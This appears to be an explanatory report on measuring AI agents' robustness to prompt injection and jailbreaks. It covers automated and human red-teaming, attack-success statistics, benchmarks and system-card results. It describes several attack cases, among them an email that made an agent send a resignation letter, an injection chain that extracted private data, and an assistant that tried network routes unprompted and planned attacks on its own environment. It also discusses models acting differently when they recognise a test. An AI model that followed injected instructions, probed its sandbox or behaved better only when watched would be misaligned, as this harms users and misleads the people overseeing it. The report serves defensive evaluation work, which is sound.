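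CIOL's *How ChatGPT Atlas Is Being Hardened Against Prompt Injection Attacks* gives an example in which a user asked the Atlas agent to help draft an out-of-office reply. A malicious email contained instructions to send a resignation letter instead, and the agent followed them. A list of forbidden topics would not have caught this, because a resignation letter is harmless when the user wants to send it.

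When the attacker finds a new technique, OpenAI adds it to the browser agent's training. In its post on Atlas, quoted by ITPro, the company wrote that it continuously trains new versions against its best automated attacker and prioritizes the attacks that currently work. This process led to an update for users in December 2025. TechInformed reports that automated red-teaming had uncovered a new class of injection, and that OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and tighter safeguards around it.

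The update shows that an attack found by probing can lead to a change in a released product. It is harder to measure how much safer the process makes the agent. Suppose the attacker finds 200 injections that work, and 190 of them fail after retraining. The agent has learned to resist those 190, but it may resist little beyond attacks in the same style. A better test is to retrain the attacker against the new agent and count the attempts it needs to find an attack that works. It would also help to try attacks from people or models that had no part in the training.

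OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that agent mode gives attackers more ways in (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The company hopes to find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) emphasizes how developers should test a fix. The researchers first used automated attacks on an undefended model to try to extract private data. They then added defences and tested them, first with non-adaptive attacks and then with adaptive ones.

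Regression tests usually use non-adaptive attacks, which stay the same whatever defence they meet, whereas adaptive attacks change to get around the defence. A filter trained to recognise 100 stored injections may do very well on a test that uses the same 100 and fail as soon as an attacker rewords them. Regression tests can show that an old attack still fails, but a team also needs a fresh search to find out whether a new version would succeed.

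Google then used adversarial fine-tuning (further training on examples of attacks) to help Gemini recognise injections. It tested Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks and studied how well the training worked alongside other defences. Using adaptive attacks after this training is sensible, because a developer who tests a model only on the kind of attacks it was trained on learns very little about what a determined opponent could do.

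The comparison Anthropic published in July 2026 suggests that developers have made uneven progress. Even Claude Opus 5's 2% rate leaves failures for an automated attacker to find, which matters because a popular agent may read millions of messages.

### Probing and monitoring

Monitoring means examining what real users ask a system and how it responds, while scheduled probing means sending it test prompts. Both take place after release, and both may use the same model to judge the results.

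Probing can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, and the tester knows what each attack was meant to achieve. But because testers choose the attacks, probing can't measure how often users get harmful answers. Monitoring can estimate that frequency and may reveal failures no tester imagined, but it can detect a weakness only after someone has exploited it and the failure has reached a user.

In May 2026, Microsoft added monitoring of this kind to Foundry, whose evaluators can now score records of real sessions, including those of agents that run on Amazon's or Google's cloud. A company with an agent on Amazon's cloud could use Foundry to monitor it, but not to run test attacks on it.

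Teams should keep records of test attacks separate from records of real use. If a scheduled scan sends 2,400 hostile prompts to a system that normally receives 10,000 requests a day, that day's monitoring figures will count the test prompts as real attacks. Microsoft keeps data from test attacks on Foundry agents out of the agent service's logs. A team with its own system can do something similar by labelling its test accounts.

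If monitoring finds an odd tool call, the team can reproduce it as a probe, vary it and keep it as a regression test. If a probe finds a weakness, the team can search past sessions for signs that someone has already exploited it.

### Legal requirements

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to test them adversarially, document the testing and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A company that only builds an email assistant on such a model doesn't take on these duties, though other parts of the Act may apply.

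In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends red-teaming in its voluntary 2024 guidance on generative AI. The guidance describes several kinds of red team, including experts, members of the public, and people working with AI.

Neither text requires automated attacks. The EU Act refers to standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which allows automation, but it doesn't name a tool or specify how many attempts to make or what attack success rate is acceptable. Microsoft organises its advice on the AI Red Teaming Agent around NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and it warns customers that using the product doesn't guarantee compliance with the EU Act or any other law.

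## What repeated runs report over time

A team that scans every release soon has a series of attack success rates. A fall from 6% to 3% may mean the system has become safer, but the rate can also fall because the attacks are old, the attacker model works poorly against the new target, or the scorer now misses more failures.

### Four sources of change

The target, the set of attacks, the attacker model or the scorer may change between two runs. The team wants to learn about the target, which includes the model and the instructions, tools and filters around it. The other three are used to measure the target, and they can change even when the team doesn't change them, for example when a provider updates the model used as the scorer.

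The simplest way to isolate the target is to keep a fixed set of attacks and run it with the same scorer and settings every time. The team also needs a fresh set of newer attacks, which it should run on both the old and the new version of the target. Suppose a company tests an email assistant in March and June and gets these attack success rates:

| | March attacks | June attacks |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 6% | 11% |
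| June version | 2% | 9% |

The June version did better on both sets of attacks, but a chart with one point per scan would show a rise from 6% to 9%, making the assistant look worse, because the June attacks were stronger. The improvement is smaller on the new attacks, which suggests that some of the progress was specific to the old ones. To make this comparison, the company has to run the new attacks on the old model before the provider retires it.

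A change of scorer is easier to check because the team can run both scorers on the stored replies and compare the verdicts. If the attacker model has changed, the team can run the old and new attackers against one unchanged target.

### Comparing two releases

Chance can also move the rate. Suppose a scan records 12 successes in 400 attempts on one release and 20 in 400 on the next, a rise from 3% to 5%. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

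√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/400 + 1/400)),

where *p* is the combined rate, 32/800 or 4%. This gives about 1.4 percentage points, so the two-point rise is about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally safe releases would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time, which is too often to call the result a regression.

The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 4.7, so the result doesn't show that the releases are equally safe either. The team would need about 1,500 independent attempts on each release to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 3% to 5%.

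Repeated objectives weaken the evidence further. If the 400 attempts consisted of ten at each of 40 objectives, attempts at the same objective would tend to succeed or fail together. To account for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per objective and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, so the 400 attempts carry about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the rise is only 0.6 standard errors.

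That calculation treats the two scans as using different objectives. If they used the same 40, the team can compare the releases objective by objective, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty. It may find that all eight extra successes came from one objective, which went from none in ten to eight in ten. The overall rate would still be weak evidence of a general decline, but that one objective has very probably become easier to achieve, because a change that large would rarely occur by chance, even among 40 objectives. An engineer can run more attempts at that objective to check.

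Comparing each release only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Suppose five releases in a row have 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 successful attacks in 400 independent attempts each. Each increase is less than 0.8 standard errors, but the total increase from first to last is 2.6. A team should therefore also compare each new release with an early one.

### The Phi-3 operation

Microsoft's work on Phi-3, a series of small language models from 2024, is the main published example of repeated testing with PyRIT. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that the company's red team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidate models in 15 categories of harm, including phishing, hate speech and false information about elections. The team ran more than a thousand prompts through PyRIT.

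*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), a Microsoft report, describes a "break-fix" cycle. The developers trained a model on safety data, measured it on benchmarks and gave the best versions to the red team. They used the red team's findings to create more training data and repeated the cycle several times.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, while the other used encodings, published jailbreaks and gradual persuasion. The team tested both kinds of user in single messages and in conversations of five or eight turns. PyRIT automated most of this, but people tried the Crescendo-like attacks by hand. People also checked PyRIT's scores and corrected the mistakes, which reduces the chance that scorer errors produced the result.

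Microsoft then ran prompts from the red team on the models from before and after several rounds. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average. Both papers warn that the percentages of harmful responses are inflated, because the red team wrote the prompts to elicit harm. The prompts were the same both times, so the reduction is more informative than either percentage, but it may not apply to other prompts.

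The attacks may also not have been new to the retrained models. The red team's findings helped shape the training data, and Microsoft's account of the test doesn't mention keeping any prompts out of training. If the models had trained on those prompts or close copies, the 75% reduction would partly reflect how well they had learned particular examples. The red team did work independently of the training team, though, and its harm categories didn't necessarily match those in the training data.

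A stronger test would keep whole techniques out of training. For example, the developers could train on failures from role-play attacks and test with encoded prompts. Splitting the prompts at random would be less convincing, because rewordings of the same attack would end up in both the training and test sets.

Other results in Microsoft's report suggest a smaller improvement. In a separate automated jailbreak test, the final Phi-3 models produced harmful content in 11% to 12% of cases, compared with 15% for Phi-2. This comparison is different because Phi-2 is an older model, not an early version of Phi-3. Later in 2024, the red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a newer model in the series, by hand in four languages. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role play over several turns produced violent content and hate speech in all four languages.

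The final Phi-3 models also refused between 12% and 26% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test. A series of attack results therefore needs a matching series of refusal rates on harmless requests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a fix may create a new risk. They suggest that continual attack and repair may make a system harder to attack than a single round of red-teaming would.

### How a fixed set goes stale

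Repeating the same attacks becomes less informative over time. Developers train models on the failures they find, and published attacks may enter the training data of later models. Meanwhile, real attackers move on to other methods. If the success rate reaches zero, a team can still use the attacks to detect old failures that return, but not to measure further improvement.

According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark for prompt injection in its report on Claude Opus 5 because Claude models had nearly reached the benchmark's limit. Anthropic developed the new benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and the UK and US government institutes for AI testing. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had proved widely effective. The change ended the old series of results, but Anthropic also ran earlier models on the new benchmark,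 and their results begin a new series.

Gradually updating the attack set can distort the trend in success rate. Suppose 12 of 400 attacks succeed, and the team discards 300 that never work. The success rate rises from 3% to 12% although the target hasn't changed. Adding 400 attacks that never work to the original set would halve the rate to 1.5%. A team that changes its set should publish the success rate for the attacks common to both versions, as well as the rate for the whole new set.

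### Thousands of copies of one attack

A large number of successful attacks may rely on only a few tricks. Suppose a scan finds 500 successes, of which 450 are rewordings of one trick and the other 50 use ten different tricks. The developer blocks the common trick, and the next scan finds only the other 50 successes. The number of successes has fallen by 90%, but the number of tricks known to work has fallen only from 11 to 10.

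In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on a larger collection of prompt injections had left agents easier to hijack. The report was based on *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two methods that train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Each method attacked the same two small open models on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, and the researchers kept every injection that worked.

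On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the target to resist each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to copy correct actions.

They tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks that were not in the training. One, ChatInject, used prepared text that imitates the formatting of a chat. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts per task. For each agent, the researchers reported the result of the most successful attack, shown here as the number of tasks hijacked:

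| Target and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four cases, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 injections), so comparing them shows little about the effect of size. On Qwen, the larger collection did worse with one training method and slightly better with the other. Even the gap between 11 and 19 is only about 1.8 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Zorz also points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple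 attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are high by design.

The experiment shows that a tool can find many more successful attacks without producing a safer agent. It compares agents trained on different collections, so it doesn't show that training made an agent worse than an untrained one.

The researchers suspect that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both methods have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

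To measure variety of strategy, He and colleagues first had a language model explain how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the explanations into lists of numbers and looked for a small set of strategies that could be combined to reproduce them. In mathematical terms, they minimised

½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁.

*X* contains the explanations, *D* the strategies, and *Γ* the weight of each strategy in each explanation. The first term is the error in reproducing the explanations, and the second penalizes using many strategies for a single explanation.

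When a new attack arrives, the method picks the known strategies that best match it. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those strategies explain the attack. The researchers rescale this rating to get the Explainability Score, which runs from 0, when the attack's strategy is new, to 1, when the collection already covers it.

The researchers applied this measure to the ChatInject attacks as each collection grew. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its collection should explain more of these unseen attacks as it grows. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first 50 of its 250 training steps.

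The researchers' own attacker, part of the PIPETTE system, earns an extra reward when a successful attack has a low Explainability Score. Its collection of 8,299 injections scored about 0.60 on Qwen. This was the largest collection, and it produced the most resistant agent in all four cases. After reinforcement learning on it, the Qwen agent's worst result was 8 hijacked tasks out of 40. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. Isolating the effect of variety would require training on collections of equal size with different numbers of strategies.

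The measure also depends on the language models that write the explanations and assign the ratings. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a method called ASPIRE that instead counts unique combinations of consequence, method and environment. The total depends on how finely the tester divides each category. According to *AutoPI*, most earlier tools for automated prompt injection focus on success rates and efficiency and don't make variety an explicit goal.

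OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) sets variety as a goal because an attacker with many styles is more useful for training a defence. A team that reports its number of successful attacks over time should also report the number of distinct strategies, counted the same way each time.

### Attack results in successive system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's cards from late 2025 to mid-2026 contain unusually detailed results for prompt injection, but the tests vary:

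| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding with an adaptive attacker, no added safeguards | 7.03% | – |
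| Claude Opus 4.8 | New benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | New benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. In sequence, the single-attempt rates rise from 4.7% to 17.8% and then fall to 0.2%, but most of that movement could come from the change of test.

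Comparing the coding results directly is just as misleading. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack, while VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with added safeguards. The newer model may have been weaker, or the attacker may have been stronger. Running the same attacker on both models would show which explanation is right.

The last two rows of the table are a better comparison, because the test was the same for both models. The fall in the 15-attempt rate from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence of progress on this set of attacks. The evidence is weaker than 1,130 independent attacks would provide, because the attacks share 28 scenarios, and a few of those could account for much of the change. On the same benchmark, Schneier on Security lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 20.8%, about the same as its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

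The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser version of Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, this result would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios.

The attacker model can affect these comparisons too. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, also tested the model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in 85 situations taken from the work of coding and personal assistants. The report advises caution in comparing different models because Shade was trained against Claude models. Shade might therefore be especially good at finding Claude's weaknesses. If a developer had trained its model on Shade's output, that model might look safer than it is.

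In one of its cards, Anthropic reports results from a fixed benchmark separately from those with adaptive attackers, which helps because the two sets of results can move in different directions. A single overall rate would also hide mixed results like those for Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic, the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment but was slightly easier to influence with harmful system instructions. On hacking-related coding requests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

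### Effort as a measure of progress

A success rate shows how often an attack works within a set budget. Evaluators can also measure how much effort an attacker needs to succeed. This measure is closer to the usual goal of computer security, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each, the institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and tested it on requests about biological misuse. Finding one for the first system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

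A success rate would not have shown this improvement, because the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

The 40-fold figure is based on only two systems, though, and the time needed to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck and on the experts' skill. If the experts improved during those six months, the figure understates the progress. It also measures only the time needed for discovery. Once someone publishes the new method, another attacker may be able to use it in minutes.

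Progress was also uneven. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that tracked only biological misuse could report great progress while leaving other subjects poorly protected.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097) in results from a public competition. It attributes better safeguards mainly to the work developers put into them. Panfilov and colleagues found a stronger link with capability when models did the attacking, so the relationship may depend on the attacker. Either way, a team can't assume that a newer model will be safer.

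*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in dollars. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. None of the attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so FAR.AI could only estimate that a universal jailbreak for either model would cost at least $14,000. Comparing dollar costs over time requires care, because an attack becomes cheaper when the attacker model's price falls, even if the target stays the same.

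Teams that use PyRIT can measure effort by recording how many attempts each objective takes. For example, an attacker might achieve all 100 objectives within 500 attempts each on two successive releases, while the median number of attempts rises from 20 to 200. The success rate would be 100% for both releases and would not reflect the increase in effort.

Some objectives will still be unbroken when the budget runs out. The team should record these as "more than 500 attempts" and keep them in the calculation. Dropping them would exclude the objectives that were hardest to break, and a safer release may then look unchanged.

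## Automated and human red-teaming compared

Whether people or software are better at red-teaming depends on what is being compared. One side may work faster or make more attempts without being more likely to achieve a given objective. For example, a person with a different idea may succeed where 500 automated attempts failed. Success on known objectives also doesn't show who would discover a failure that nobody had listed, or who can judge how serious it is.

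Software is clearly faster than human testers and can try many more attacks. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven expert testers worked for 144 hours in total and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, or about 20 an hour. Dreadnode's agent ran more than 2,500 trials an hour. That is over a hundred times the experts' rate, although the tasks were different and one careful strategy may be worth many automated variations. The experts cost about $20,000, and 386 of their strategies worked against at least one model, which comes to roughly $52 per successful strategy.

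Microsoft's claim that PyRIT did weeks of work in hours fits these figures. But it covers only one category of harm on one Copilot product, and Microsoft gives no timings for a team doing the same work by hand. In the same announcement, Microsoft wrote that automation does not replace manual probing, which testers often need to find blind spots.

### Success on known objectives

Three direct comparisons from 2024 and 2025 have conflicting results on whether automated or human red-teaming succeeds more often. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) studied Crucible, a website where users try to extract secrets from protected AI systems. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

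Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI found the opposite in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Their human testers tried to get models with special defences to give harmful answers to 240 requests. Against three of the defences, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared a public contest with an automated search on 29 AgentDojo scenarios. Together, the contest entrants broke all 29, while the search broke 69%.

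The three studies set up the contest between people and software very differently:

| | Crucible | Scale AI | AgentDojo contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,674 users of a free website, from casual to heavy users | Experienced testers, at least six per defence | More than 500 entrants of mixed skill |
| Their incentive | Solving the puzzle, sometimes in a competition | Commissioned work | $14,600 for the top seven, and $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge |
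| Their limits | No set time | 30 minutes each, with up to three testers per request | No fixed number of attempts |
| Automation | Programs that the users ran | Six published attacks | One search program that used Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Its limits | None set | One message per conversation | One run per scenario, up to 800 queries |
| What counts as a success | One user solves one challenge | Any tester, or any of the six attacks, gets a harmful answer | Any entrant, or the program, breaks a scenario |

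An "automated" approach at Crucible meant that the user chose to send requests by program instead of typing them, and in more than half of the 347 automated cases the user also worked by hand. People who write a program for a puzzle are probably more skilled and more determined than people who type a few messages and leave. The labelling also makes manual attempts look less successful, because the researchers' initial rules counted every session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who gave up after three messages counts as a manual failure.

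Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so differences in difficulty between them don't explain the result. Persistence may explain much of it, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. In one case, a program sent 613 unsuccessful requests to a chatbot that guarded a database table, then got the contents with a request that misspelled the table's name. Few people would have made that many attempts by hand. By contrast, someone working manually solved another challenge on the twelfth attempt by turning the secret into the answer to a riddle.

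Manual solutions at Crucible were faster when they worked, but Mulla and colleagues' timings are inconsistent. Their median times of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones differ by a factor of almost eight, yet the paper reports a 5.2-fold advantage. It also gives a manual solving time for a challenge that, according to its own table, nobody solved by hand. The gap may partly reflect which puzzles users chose to automate, since few would automate one they could solve in a minute. Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and employs the researchers, also sells automated red-teaming.

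The Scale AI study compared human testers, who could hold conversations, with automated attacks limited to single messages, so its results reflect that difference as much as the difference between people and software. About 92% of the successful human attacks on the 240 requests took more than one turn. The researchers left out Crescendo, the obvious automated rival, because its code wasn't yet public. PyRIT now includes Crescendo and other multi-turn attacks, so the gap measured in 2024 is weak evidence of the gap today. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison and note that the human testers cost far more.

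A defence called CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than a rival called RR, but human testers broke CYGNET more often than RR. The automated results for CYGNET came from the paper that introduced it, so the reversal is uncertain. If the reversal is real, a team that chose between the two by automated scan would have picked the defence that was weaker against human attackers.

Human entrants in the AgentDojo contest collectively broke all 29 scenarios, but their many attempts made at least one success on each more likely. The program ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have helped it considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, or about 22, compared with the program's 20, and the other two did worse than the program. A difference of two scenarios is too small to show that even the best entrant was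 better than the program.

The entrants were at a disadvantage because they didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, while the program received the confidence scores of any filter it was trying to evade. For a developer, the important result is that the program failed to break nine scenarios that someone else could.

### Contests and stronger attackers

Gray Swan held a much larger contest, with no automated side, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successes, for speed and for breaking a model first. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of target behaviour. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded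 in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the attacks and replayed them automatically on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most of the agents failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. This set of attacks became the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic has since replaced.

By autumn 2026, replaying attacks from Gray Swan's contests had largely stopped working on the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) cites success rates below 1% on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and concludes that human red-teaming in these contests is close to saturation. That conclusion goes too far, because stored attacks can't adapt. The low rates show that the models resist existing attacks, but people may still be able to write new ones that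 succeed.

The same study describes a new automated attacker, a group of agents that exchange notes as they search for injections. Its strongest configurations succeeded against even the most robust models. An older open-source attacker, Siren, had rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models, so automated attackers have improved greatly. We still don't know whether they have overtaken people. To find out, researchers would have to let skilled people attack the same new models and give them enough time to revise their attacks.

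Developers still pay people to attack their models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition that ran until early November with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that clever testers in the first contest, in 2024, could usually break even the best-guarded models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson says that attacking agents now takes more technical skill, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. His company depends on recruiting such people, so he is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in making them sound valuable.

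### Discovering new kinds of failure

All of these studies gave the attackers their objectives, so none of them measured whether humans or automated attackers are better at discovering new kinds of failure. Some indirect evidence suggests that automated attackers stay close to what has worked. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compared each new attack with the most similar one from the previous round. In one experiment, that earlier attack had succeeded 13.4% of the time, compared with 9.3% expected by chance. Staying close is sensible because attacks similar to a past success worked more often, by about 13 percentage points, but it leaves less effort for trying something different.

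*Gandalf the Red* (2025) also criticises automated attackers for a lack of variety and proposes collecting attacks from people who play the Gandalf password game. But people repeat themselves too. The 2025 Gray Swan contest produced clusters of nearly identical attacks, including a template that worked on 58% of the target behaviours for one model. Varying attacks is also different from discovering new kinds of harm. The main evidence about such discoveries is a set of cases from Microsoft's red team.

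Bullwinkel and colleagues give several reasons why testing needs people. One is that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in different parts of a system. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn the names of an application's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the application would read, which made it write a program using those functions. Running the program gave them users' private data. The testers wrote the injections by hand, and each step depended on what they had learned about the system.

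Another operation targeted the software around the model rather than the model itself. An application that processed videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and an attacker could use a specially made file to gain access to internal resources. A scan that sends hostile messages to the model and scores the replies would not find this flaw.

People can also notice harm that occurs without an attack. To look for gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt, since a single image can't prove bias, and labelled the people in them by hand. No filter would block such a request. They argue that a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it without provoking it than when an attacker obtains it, yet most research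 concerns attackers.

They also say that testing needs specialists to judge technical content, people who know what counts as harmful in other cultures, and people with emotional intelligence. For example, the team played users who had lost a relative or who spoke of harming themselves. Whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable in these cases depends on how the user might take it.

### Which human advantages have narrowed

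Newer models can do some of this work. OpenAI's automated attacker for its Atlas browser looks for attacks that unfold over hundreds of steps, so people are no longer the only ones who can combine steps. A firm that tests AI agents for clients reports on Mondaq that it gained complete control of a consumer assistant's computer environment through the ordinary chat window. The assistant carried out most of the attack itself. When one route to the outside network failed, it tried others without being told to, and later it scanned its surroundings and wrote a plan for attacking them. The testers still chose the direction and decided what the results meant. This is one anecdote from a company that sells such testing, and it includes no comparison with an automated tester.

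Automated tools can also simulate a distressed user, as tests in Petri and PyRIT already do. Defining a good reply is harder. Microsoft is writing guidelines for this with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine, covering the scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible effects on the user. A model judge could apply such guidelines once people have written them, but how well it would do so is an open question. A blind comparison with clinicians could answer it.

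Language is less of an obstacle than it was because a model can write probes in many languages. Microsoft found that the refusals Phi-3.5 learned in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But translating an English list of harms doesn't reveal what would be dangerous or insulting in another political setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this as an open question. Their case for cultural knowledge is reasonable, but it rests on argument, as does their claim that only people can assess the full range of interactions users may have with an AI system.

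PyRIT's GPT-4o judge agreed with human graders much less on exploits than on violence, which supports the case for specialists. A newer judge might close part of the gap, but an attacker trained against any automated scorer can learn to exploit its mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not a meaningful attack. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand for this reason. They also needed human judges in the contest because AgentDojo's automatic rules sometimes gave the wrong verdict.

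### From a clean scan to a safe system

Even setting aside the statistical limits on any zero result, a developer can infer that a system is safe from an automated scan that found no failures only if four assumptions hold. The attacks in the scan must resemble future attacks, and the listed harms must be the ones that matter. The tested system must also be the one people will use, and it must behave the same way whether or not it detects a test.

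Nasr and colleagues' results on GPT-5 Mini are strong evidence against relying on stored attacks. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on the model, either alone or with any of seven added defences, so a scan using that attack would have found nothing in all eight setups. The search program, which revised its attacks in response to feedback, succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases.

Few real attackers may go to such trouble. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector, in which the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching logos. A clean scan can therefore support the narrower but still useful claim that a system resists common attacks. However, adaptive attacks will become more common as the models that run them get cheaper. Developers can improve the evidence by adding an adaptive attacker to the scan, though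 the nine scenarios that only people broke show that an adaptive search can also miss vulnerabilities.

A scan can't find a harm it wasn't set up to test for, such as an automated phone scammer or a security hole in a video program. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI model or in ordinary software. In a review they cite, none of the 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported scanning a system for weaknesses before attacking it, which is a routine step in computer security. The list of harms to test for can also include some that hardly matter. Sinha and colleagues say some jailbreak research doesn't account for the possibility that an attacker could get the same content from a web search.

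No method finds every unknown harm, so it would be unfair to reject scans for missing some. The practical approach is to base the list of harms to test for on who might attack the system, what they want and what they could do. This makes the list more likely to cover the most serious risks. People still have to judge what belongs on it, and a clean scan is no evidence that they judged correctly.

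Developers can scan a system at release and after every update, but an agent may change between updates. In the case described on Mondaq, the assistant's safety rules were in an ordinary text file that its own account could edit. The testers removed the rules, and the assistant became more willing to help them plan attacks. A clean scan from the day before would not have applied to the changed assistant. Limits enforced outside the agent don't have this weakness.

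A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The Petri results give this worry some support. After Anthropic made its situations more realistic, Claude models still said they were in a test, though about half as often, and a model may suspect a test without saying so.

The objection has less force for jailbreaks than for the unprompted misbehaviour that Petri tests for. A request for a dangerous recipe looks like an attack whether a tester or a criminal sends it, so a target that refuses the tester may well refuse the criminal too. A target could also behave worse in a test if it identifies the money and the emails as fake. That may partly explain why some models took fewer drastic actions in Petri's more realistic situations.

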